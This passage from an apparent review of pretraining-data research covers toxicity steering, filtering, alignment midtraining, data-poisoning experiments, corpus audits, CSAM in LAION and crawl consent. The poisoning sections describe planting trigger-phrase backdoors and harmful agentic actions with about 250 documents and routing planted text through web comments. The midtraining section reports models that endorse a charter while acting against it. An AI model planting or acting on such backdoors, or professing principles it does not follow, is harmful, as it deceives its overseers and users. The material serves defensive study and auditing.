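Steering means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way while the model writes. With weak steering, the two models had almost the same loss on ordinary text, 2.63 and 2.65, so the 4chan model did not become less toxic by becoming less competent. With strong steering, the 4chan model's toxicity fell to 2.6, but its loss rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model with the same steering. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and less well at higher percentages.

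Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their directions overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of concept i. An entanglement of 0 means that steering the concept doesn't affect the others, and an entanglement of 1 means that another concept has exactly the same direction. In a tiny artificial network, a rare concept was more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples of it. Simple classifiers that read the language models' internal activity also identified toxic text slightly more accurately after the models were trained on 4chan.

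The result depends on what the developer does afterwards. Fine-tuning on conversations made only a small difference, and without any correction the 4chan model was clearly worse. The experiment therefore does not support adding toxic text to a base model that others will use as it is. The 4chan models were also trained on more text, because the 4chan data was added to a fixed amount of clean text.

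Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data need not interfere with later safety training if the filter removes individual tokens rather than whole documents. In their experiment, they taught their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

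The researchers do not think this contradicts the work on toxicity. A model that has never learned medicine can recognise a health question by its unfamiliar terms. Insults often consist of words the model has seen in harmless text, so it needs examples to learn when they are abusive. The filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another.

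O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize a similar distinction. They suggest that a filter can remove precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, because it comes from a small number of documents. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. Nobody has tested this hypothesis by filtering both kinds of material from the same corpus.

The results on AI stories fit the hypothesis only partly. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices, but adding aligned stories lowered it much further. Many of those stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. This might teach a model more than leaving the subject out, though the experiments did not separate the effect of presenting the harmful idea from the effect of showing the AI reject it.

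### Larger models

Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer are far smaller than the leading commercial models and go through simpler post-training. Several groups have since trained larger models on stories and documents about AI conduct to test the material's effect. They mostly added it during midtraining, because that is much cheaper than repeating pretraining.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. One version was trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The experiment left out safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

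The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, although the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On realistic conversations, documents about aligned and misaligned AI gave similar results, and neither kind made the model worse than the version trained without them. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, the average differences were not significant. In one test of concern for people's long-term interests, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make a model more aware of the issue. The trial was preliminary, and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

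Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had more success by training models, before fine-tuning, on documents about a model spec, which is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents described. The documents evidently affected what the models learned from the fine-tuning examples.

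Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined when training on documents about AI behavior shapes what a model learns from later examples, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers that choose the cheapest option. They trained copies of the largest model on 190 million tokens from one set or the other, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In new cases where the two choices differed, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

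The researchers then found that a few examples of the task itself outweighed a very large amount of text about it. When they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The opposite change cut the cost model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

When the researchers asked the charter model about its principles, it endorsed the charter about as often as before. An auditor who interviewed the model, or who searched its midtraining data and found thousands of documents in favour of fairness, would have had no reason to expect it to choose the cheapest crew.

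The documents' effect also generalized poorly to rules that the later examples did not demonstrate. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% after training on unrelated text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The effect was weaker still when the documents described the rules without giving examples of an AI following them. In another test, the researchers replaced fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and the charter documents' advantage over unrelated text fell from 34 percentage points to 8.

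Most of these results come from a single training run per condition and one fictional task. Baines and colleagues also used published methods, and they expect that commercial developers have better ones. They cite several studies with mixed results. *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), for example, found improvements in several settings but weaker ones when something actively pushed the model to misbehave. In a study that Young summarises, researchers trained Nemotron 120B on documents describing an AI that could be misaligned in a special mode but was aligned outside it. They report that this gave them some control over where misalignment spread. Baines and colleagues say the results were sensitive to the details of training.

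Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it trains Claude on such documents, which it generates from its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. It found that training on these documents, training on examples of good responses to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning all helped to reduce misaligned behaviour in tests unlike the training data. This is the best evidence that the approach can help a leading commercial model, though it comes from the developer, which used the documents together with post-training designed to support them. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, has become more cautious about the method, and *Announcing Geodesic Research* describes it as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through commercial post-training.

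Researchers have published much less about removing a subject from a very large model's training data. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with model size, so filtering might work even better at commercial scale. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but that none gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

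## Experiments with a few documents in a very large dataset

The stories about AI in Tice and colleagues' experiment made up about 1% of the training text, which would be 330 billion tokens in a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Harmful material that gets into a corpus by accident or malice is usually much rarer. Researchers have tested whether a larger corpus dilutes the effect of such material by using poisoned documents, which are training documents planted to give a model an unwanted behaviour. In the largest of these experiments, dilution made almost no difference.

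### The same number at every size

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the researchers ran every combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents three times.

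The documents were meant to make a model write nonsense after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the phrase. Nonsense has high perplexity, so they compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted it as a success if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text had noticeably degraded.

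The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The result was nearly the same across sizes even though the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, made up 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest.

Comparing models of different sizes cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out the dilution. The runs with half and twice the data varied the amount of clean text while keeping the model size fixed, and they gave similar results, but they cover only a fourfold difference in data.

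Other experiments by Souly and colleagues covered wider ranges. They continued the training of a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time trying to make it switch from English to German, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time. The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

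success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

Here n is the total number of examples and m is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. The formula also predicts that 32 to 37 poisoned examples are enough for 80% success, but the actual runs required more, so its general shape is more trustworthy than its exact predictions.

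### Harder behaviours and larger models

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models a more complicated behavior than writing nonsense, which was to take a harmful action while operating a user's computer. They trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, put them through ordinary post-training, and gave each model 32 tries at about 1,000 test prompts. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the models took the action.

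Larger numbers of documents gave erratic results. With 50,000 documents, the smallest model took the action at least once on 0.6% of prompts, the middle one on 20.8% and the largest on 0.8%. The number of documents was the same for all three models, and the share of poisoned text fell steadily from the smallest model's corpus to the largest's, so neither explains why the middle model's rate was so much higher. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the difference. When Hu and colleagues repeated a different test three times with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the results ranged from 24% to 84%.

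It is also unclear how long a planted behaviour lasts. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, the switch to German slowly faded when the model trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers removed it almost completely. But those examples corrected the exact planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about it would have no reason to write them.

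Nobody has tested whether a constant number of documents is still enough at the scale of the leading commercial models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 127 times as much text as the largest model in the experiment. In that corpus, 250 documents of the same length would make up about one token in 80 million. Nothing in the trend suggests that this would be too few, but the trend would have to hold far beyond the range tested.

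### How much outside text reaches a corpus

A poisoned document affects a model only if it survives the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text written by someone other than a website's owner passes such filters. They studied readers' comments on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and ran the pages through the main steps that Ai2 used to build Dolma 3. They replaced existing comments with test text in their own copies of the pages, so they posted nothing on real websites.

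About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The extraction program kept the comment text on 71.9% of those pages, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the rules, the English filter and the quality classifier. Multiplying the three gives the share of crawled pages that would carry such text into the corpus:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure for pages with comments is a share of crawled pages, not of the corpus. Ai2's rules and English filter removed about 85% of crawled pages, so pages with comments probably make up several times 0.13% of the documents that remain.

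The estimate may also be too high, because it treats every page with comments as open to new ones, although many sites moderate them. It also covers only one pipeline. Whether planted text reaches the training data depends on its route. Graf and colleagues found that the text of automated adverts does not reach a corpus built from Common Crawl, because the crawler saves a page before its adverts load. Rewriting by a language model, which developers now apply to much of their data, removed planted nonsense but preserved about two thirds of planted claims.

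Most comments are harmless, but the finding matters for provenance. A corpus usually records where a page came from but not who wrote each paragraph, so an auditor who trusts a newspaper's domain may also be trusting text that strangers posted in the comments under its articles.

### Testing the effect of comments

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival. These passages made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The researchers measured how often each model favoured the same company on new questions, compared with a model of the same size trained on clean text.

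At the highest share, the preference rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. At the lowest share, it rose by 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. Because the larger models trained on proportionally more text, the same share gave them more planted tokens. This makes it possible to compare models that trained on similar amounts of planted text at very different shares. The token counts below assume 40 training tokens per parameter, the ratio the researchers used.

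| Model size | Planted share | Planted tokens | Rise before post-training | Rise after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 0.60 million | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
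| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before post-training, the first and last pairs match closely despite a tenfold difference in share, but the middle pair matches less well. Within the 65-million-parameter model, raising both the share and the count tenfold doubled or tripled the effect. These results support Souly and colleagues' conclusion for a different kind of behaviour, an opinion about a company, although the amount of data and the size of the model again changed together.

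Post-training on clean conversations weakened the preference, especially in the larger models. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a remaining difference of two or three points means little.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained all three of their models on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and the effect after post-training grew with model size. In the more effective of their two tests, the smallest, middle and largest models took the harmful action at least once in 32 tries on 13%, 52% and 93% of prompts, respectively. The two studies planted different behaviours and used different post-training, and no experiment has yet shown which difference explains the opposite trends. Post-training may therefore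 not remove the effects of poisoned documents that the filters missed.

### When count matters and when share does

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how bad data affects a model's general quality. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, for different shares of corrupted training text, ε, and found that the results roughly followed a power law:

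Δ ≈ C·ε^a

The exponent a should be 2 if a model's loss responds smoothly to bad data and training on clean data alone would have found the best parameters. One tenth as much bad data would then do one hundredth of the damage. In the researchers' models, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and length of training.

To explain this, they analysed a simple artificial model in which each training example carries information about just one feature. The damage depends on how many clean examples each feature has. If every feature has plenty, the bad examples are averaged in with them and shift each estimate by an amount proportional to ε. The damage is the square of that shift, or (ετ)², where τ is a cap on how much one example can influence the result. If each feature has only a few clean examples, one bad example can ruin the estimate for its feature. A smaller ε then reduces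 the number of features affected but not the damage to each, so the total damage is proportional to ετ².

The best choice of τ also depends on ε, which changes the exponents. The exponent a becomes 2 − 2/q when clean data is plentiful and q/(q + 2) when it is scarce, where a higher q means extreme examples are rarer. If q is 2, cutting the share of bad data a hundredfold reduces the damage a hundredfold when clean data is plentiful, but only tenfold when it is scarce.

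The size of the whole corpus can be misleading. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 accurate pages and ten false ones about a famous city, but only one accurate page and one false one about an obscure village. The false pages about the city are a small minority of what the model learns about it. Adding a billion pages about other subjects would make the false page about the village a tiny share of the corpus, but it would still be half of what the corpus contains about the village.

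This reasoning fits the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found, since a model learns almost nothing about how to respond to a phrase from ordinary text that never contains it. It may also help explain why Wei and colleagues saw dilution when they planted book passages, which share words and constructions with the rest of the corpus. Both explanations go beyond what the theory establishes, because Halder and colleagues modelled overall quality, not behaviour triggered by a phrase, and they present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

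A second theory concerns how networks learn. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved the equations for a single artificial neuron that learns to sort points into two classes. They calculated how strong a planted signal must be to change the neuron's answers when poisoned examples make up a share π of one class. The required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2) if the neuron can use only fixed features, and to π^(−1/4) if it can learn a feature of its own. If the share falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the signal must therefore become ten times as strong with fixed features, but only about three times as strong with a learned one.

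Small networks trained on images also needed a weaker signal when they could learn their own features. Modern language models learn their own features too, which may explain why a low share protects them less than older theory predicted. It does not explain why an attack would need a constant number of documents, because in both cases a lower share still makes the attack harder.

### Clean data that makes the effect stronger

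Adding clean data can help a model learn from poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a certain name appeared, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

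The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. A model trained only on the poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the relevant instruction, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. A model that sees only poisoned examples cannot tell which of their common features goes with the behaviour, and clean examples help it work that out. In a simple statistical model of this process, the share of the behaviour that the model learns is:

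L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, q is how closely the two kinds resemble each other on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. As n grows without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

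The evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models and a simple image classifier, so it may not apply to pretraining. Unrelated clean data had a much weaker effect or none. Clarke and colleagues also cite studies in which dilution worked. In one, by Rando and Tramèr, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data used in post-training failed to plant a behaviour that worked across all kinds of request.

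### What a low percentage tells an auditor

A dataset in which 99.99% of documents are harmless can still contain many harmful ones. The final mix of Dolma 3 has 3.15 billion web documents, and 0.01% of that is 315,000, more than 1,000 times the number that Souly and colleagues needed. A low percentage of harmful documents therefore does not show that a model is safe. The percentage is more informative about subjects on which the dataset has plenty of sound material. For a rare name or phrase, an auditor needs to know how many documents mention it and what they say, and a random sample will probably contain none of them.

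Checking documents one at a time has a similar weakness. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues' results also indicate that a batch of data may look harmless when a developer tests it alone but have an effect when combined with the rest of the corpus. Ordinary tests of the finished model may also miss the problem, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

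An auditor also cannot replace the percentage with a safe number of documents. The threshold for nonsense text was between 100 and 250 documents, but 2,500 documents had almost no effect in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has measured the threshold for most behaviours that would worry a developer.

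## Audits that open the dataset and look

Even with full access to a corpus, an auditor has to choose which documents to read. The simplest choice is a random sample. If a share p of the documents is harmful, the chance that a sample of n documents contains none of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a fraction p of the documents in a dataset is harmful, a random sample of n documents has a 5% chance of containing none of them when np is about 3. An auditor therefore needs to sample about 3/p documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

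Suppose a corpus of 15 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The share p is then one in 60 million, so the sample needs 180 million documents. Reading them at one a minute would take 1,500 working years, and the reader would come across about three of the 250.

Sampling works well for measuring common material. A few thousand random pages are enough to estimate how much of a corpus is in Spanish, however large the corpus is. Sampling is much less useful for ruling out rare material. If an auditor finds nothing harmful in 10,000 random documents, they can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 0.03%, but a corpus of 15 billion documents could still contain nearly 4.5 million harmful ones.

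### Why classifiers don't solve the problem

Software can go through all 15 billion documents, but it makes mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of the documents are harmful and a classifier misjudges 1% of the harmful documents and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 14.85 million | 150,000 |
| Harmless documents | 149.85 million | 14.8 billion |

Only 9% of the flagged documents are harmful, because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The classifier also misses 150,000 harmful documents, which is 600 times the number in the poisoning example.

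The classifier's errors may not matter to a developer who only wants a cleaner corpus, since deleting everything it flags removes 99% of the harmful text and 1% of the rest. They matter more to someone who wants to measure how much of the corpus is harmful, because the classifier flags 1.1% of the documents when the true share is 0.1%. Running a second classifier with the same error rates on the flagged documents would raise the share of correct flags from 9% to 91%, but only if its errors were independent of the first classifier's. Both may well wrongly flag the same pages, such as medical advice about sex.

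Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with a much simpler detector in *What's In My Big Data?*. They searched for phone numbers in LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.3 billion image captions, by matching typical digit patterns. When they checked 100 matches by hand, only seven were phone numbers. They did the same check on C4, a corpus of web pages in which phone numbers are far more common, and 92 of 100 matches were correct.

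### What C4 contained and what its filter removed

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is small by current standards, with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. Google researchers made it from a single Common Crawl release (April 2019) and used it to train the model T5. They published the scripts for rebuilding it, but running them cost thousands of dollars. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus, put it online and examined it.

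The website that contributed the most text was Google's patent search. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so much of the text in those patents is probably machine-translated. Dodge and colleagues also looked up where 175,000 of the pages were hosted and found that 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, despite their large English-speaking populations. Hosting is a rough guide to where a page was written, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent space in an American data centre, but the gap is very large.

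Dodge and colleagues also made a version of C4 without one of its filters to see what that filter had removed. The filter dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. It removed 30 million documents, which were 8% of the total but held 21% of the tokens. The removed pages were about three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

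In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore ones the filter was meant to catch, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

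The filter also removed some kinds of English much more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each document to a dialect:

| Dialect assigned by the model | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. The removal rate implies that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the word list, so the list explains a small part of the shortage. The rest may come from the web itself, from other filters, or from the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may misclassify longer documents. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such word lists.

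Dodge and colleagues also tried to connect the content of C4 to a model's behaviour. When choosing between Jewish and Arab people, UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, tended to pick Jewish people if the answer was flattering and Arab people if it was unflattering. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The match is suggestive, but they acknowledge that they had not shown that the content of C4 caused the model's behaviour.

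### Counting across ten corpora

Elazar and colleagues also wanted to find problems that nobody had thought to search for, so they counted simple features of the data and looked for odd results. They ran 16 analyses on ten corpora, including C4 and LAION-2B-en, using standard search software and one large computer.

Document lengths in a natural collection should vary smoothly, so a spike at one length suggests that a program wrote or cut the documents. Nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, were exactly 8,194 characters long. They came from a set of mathematics problems that someone had cut to that length. C4 had no exact duplicates, but its document lengths revealed clusters of pages made from templates, including phone directory pages that differed only in the number.

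About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were exact copies of others. About half of the captions in LAION-2B-en were also exact copies, and the phrase "Front Cover" appeared a million times. An earlier audit that compared the images had put duplicates in the same dataset at about 30%. The two figures are compatible because different book covers can have the same caption, so a dataset's duplication rate depends on what the auditor compares.

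Estimates of toxic language depend even more on the method. Depending on the corpus, a classifier found it in 1% to 16.5% of documents and a fixed taxonomy found it in 0.01% to 16.6%, so the lowest figures differ by a factor of 100.

Elazar and colleagues also searched four of the corpora for the questions in 82 published tests. They found 15 of the tests to a significant extent in at least one corpus, and RedPajama contained every question in one of them. The other 67 tests did not turn up, but this search, like Marin's, misses paraphrases because it requires the exact wording of every part of a question to appear in one document. It can also count harmless overlap. Dodge and colleagues found 53.6% of the sentences from one test in C4 but only 1.8% of its questions, which is unsurprising because the sentences came from Wikipedia.

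Ai2 used these tools while building Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3, and found a bug in how it removed duplicates. Such checks are most valuable before training, when a developer can still fix the data. Other groups have built similar resources for newer corpora. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), for example, describes an index for finding problematic content in FineWeb, an open corpus of web text.

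### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, an audit found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5 billion captioned images that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The nonprofit LAION, which publishes the dataset, distributes only captions and links, so developers download the images themselves. Developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). But nobody had measured the problem, partly because private individuals may not legally search for such material.

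*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes an audit that did not require the researchers to look at the images. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained the process in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). The team started with the images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be explicit and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of known abuse images. The service accepted about five requests a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years.

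The team sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, to confirm or reject each one. The team then searched the dataset for images that an AI model represents in a similar way to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands more images to check with PhotoDNA. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn picked out images that might be new to the authorities, and the Centre checked those too. Finally, the team compared a list of exact fingerprints of known images with the fingerprints in the dataset's records.

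LAION (2024) reports 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse images that were still online, or about one in 5.8 million entries. A random sample would have needed about 17 million entries for a 95% chance of including one. Thiel's team succeeded because it looked first where the images were most likely to be, and because people checked what the software found. Those checks make false alarms unlikely. However, about 30% of the links the team tried no longer worked, and the search could easily have missed images that were not already on a list of known abuse images.

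LAION withdrew the dataset on the day the news broke and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Child-protection organisations supplied fingerprints of 16.2 million known images and links, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. After allowing for overlap, 2,236 links in the dataset matched. LAION calls this a "strict upper bound" on the number of links that lead to material known to its partners, because many are probably dead.

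In the interview, Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. LAION's count is 2.2 times Thiel's, and it includes dead links, which matter because the images may have been online when developers downloaded them for training. LAION's count is also not an upper limit on all abuse images in the dataset, because the matching used exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone resizes an image, and could not detect images that the organisations had never seen.

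Removing only the illegal links would have let anyone obtain a list of illegal images by comparing the old dataset with the new one. To prevent this, LAION also deleted about 65 million other entries that its classifier and a list of keywords marked as suspicious, so the illegal links make up about one in 29,000 of the deletions.

Finding the images did not establish how they had affected the models. Thiel argued that early versions of Stable Diffusion could generate abuse images because their training data included both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography, which the models could combine. If so, a developer could remove every illegal image from the training data and still have a model that produces such images.

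NudeNet, a much smaller dataset, went unchecked for even longer. It contains about 700,000 images, and researchers use it to train software that detects nudity. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful images of minors in it. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and the Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Its size did not prevent an audit, since PhotoDNA's usual limit would have allowed a full check in less than two days.

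### Permissions that change after the crawl

An audit of provenance can also go out of date, because website owners change the terms on which their content may be used. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 websites that had supplied text to C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb. One sample combined the 2,000 largest sources in each corpus, and the other was a random selection of 10,000 sites that appear in all three. They used the Internet Archive to retrieve monthly copies of each site's terms of service and its robots.txt file, where the owner states which pages crawlers may visit.

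In mid-2023, robots.txt files fully restricted the sites that supplied about 1% of the text in the three corpora. By April 2024, that share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from less than 3% to 20–33% in a year. News publishers accounted for much of the change. At the end of that year, nearly 45% of the news text from the largest sources was restricted, up from 3% a year earlier. Ostendorff found that Common Crawl already under-collects news sites, so new corpora that respect these restrictions will probably contain even less news.

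The headline figures overstate what any one developer has lost. Longpre and colleagues count a site as restricted if it shuts out any of seven organisations, but site owners treat the seven very differently. Among the largest sources of C4, sites holding 25.9% of the text barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl's and 4.1% for Meta's. Some owners may not have known the names of the less familiar crawlers.

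Terms of service are stricter than robots.txt. About half of the text in the three corpora came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or other uses of their content. The two documents often conflict, and most crawlers don't check terms of service. Robots.txt is a convention with no legal force, though the large search engines follow it.

These findings describe permission at the time of the audit, not at the time of the crawl. C4's text dates from April 2019, before almost any site mentioned AI training. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether owners who had set no restrictions had consented. A provenance record therefore needs both the terms and the date somebody checked them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) extends this kind of audit to datasets of captioned images, where a picture's owner may be able to object in several places.

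### Does hateful content grow with scale?

Each audit so far describes a dataset at one size. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, compared LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, with LAION-2B-en, which has 2.3 billion, and reported that hateful content had increased by nearly 12%. They randomly sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. A program called pysentimiento scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The researchers counted a caption as a failure if any of the three scores exceeded 0.5.

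The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one. That is 46 more failing captions per 100,000, a relative increase of 15%. The published figure of 12% is more cautious because it compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger one. The samples are too large for chance to plausibly explain the difference. The larger dataset also had a higher failure rate at every threshold the researchers tried, not just 0.5.

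In absolute terms the increase is much larger. These rates imply about 1.2 million failing captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en. Most of that growth would have happened even if the rate had stayed the same, because LAION-2B-en has nearly six times as many captions.

Filtering may explain the change in the rate better than size does. LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to discard poor matches. It required a score of at least 0.30 for LAION-400M but only 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. Many pairs barely pass such thresholds. Knowing Machines, a research project that examined LAION-5B, calculated that raising its thresholds by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, or 16% of the dataset. Insults and political slogans are often poor descriptions of an image, so a looser threshold could plausibly admit more of them.

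Birhane and colleagues mention the looser threshold as a possible explanation, and also suggest that LAION drew on worse parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. A developer can choose a stricter threshold, but if getting more data requires accepting worse pages, then growth itself lowers quality. LAION publishes the CLIP score of every pair, so researchers can test the threshold explanation by measuring the failure rate among only those pairs in LAION-2B-en that score at least 0.30.

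Errors by pysentimiento are a separate problem. If h is the true share of hateful captions, s is the share of them that the program catches, and f is the share of harmless captions it wrongly flags, the measured rate is:

m = s·h + f·(1 − h)

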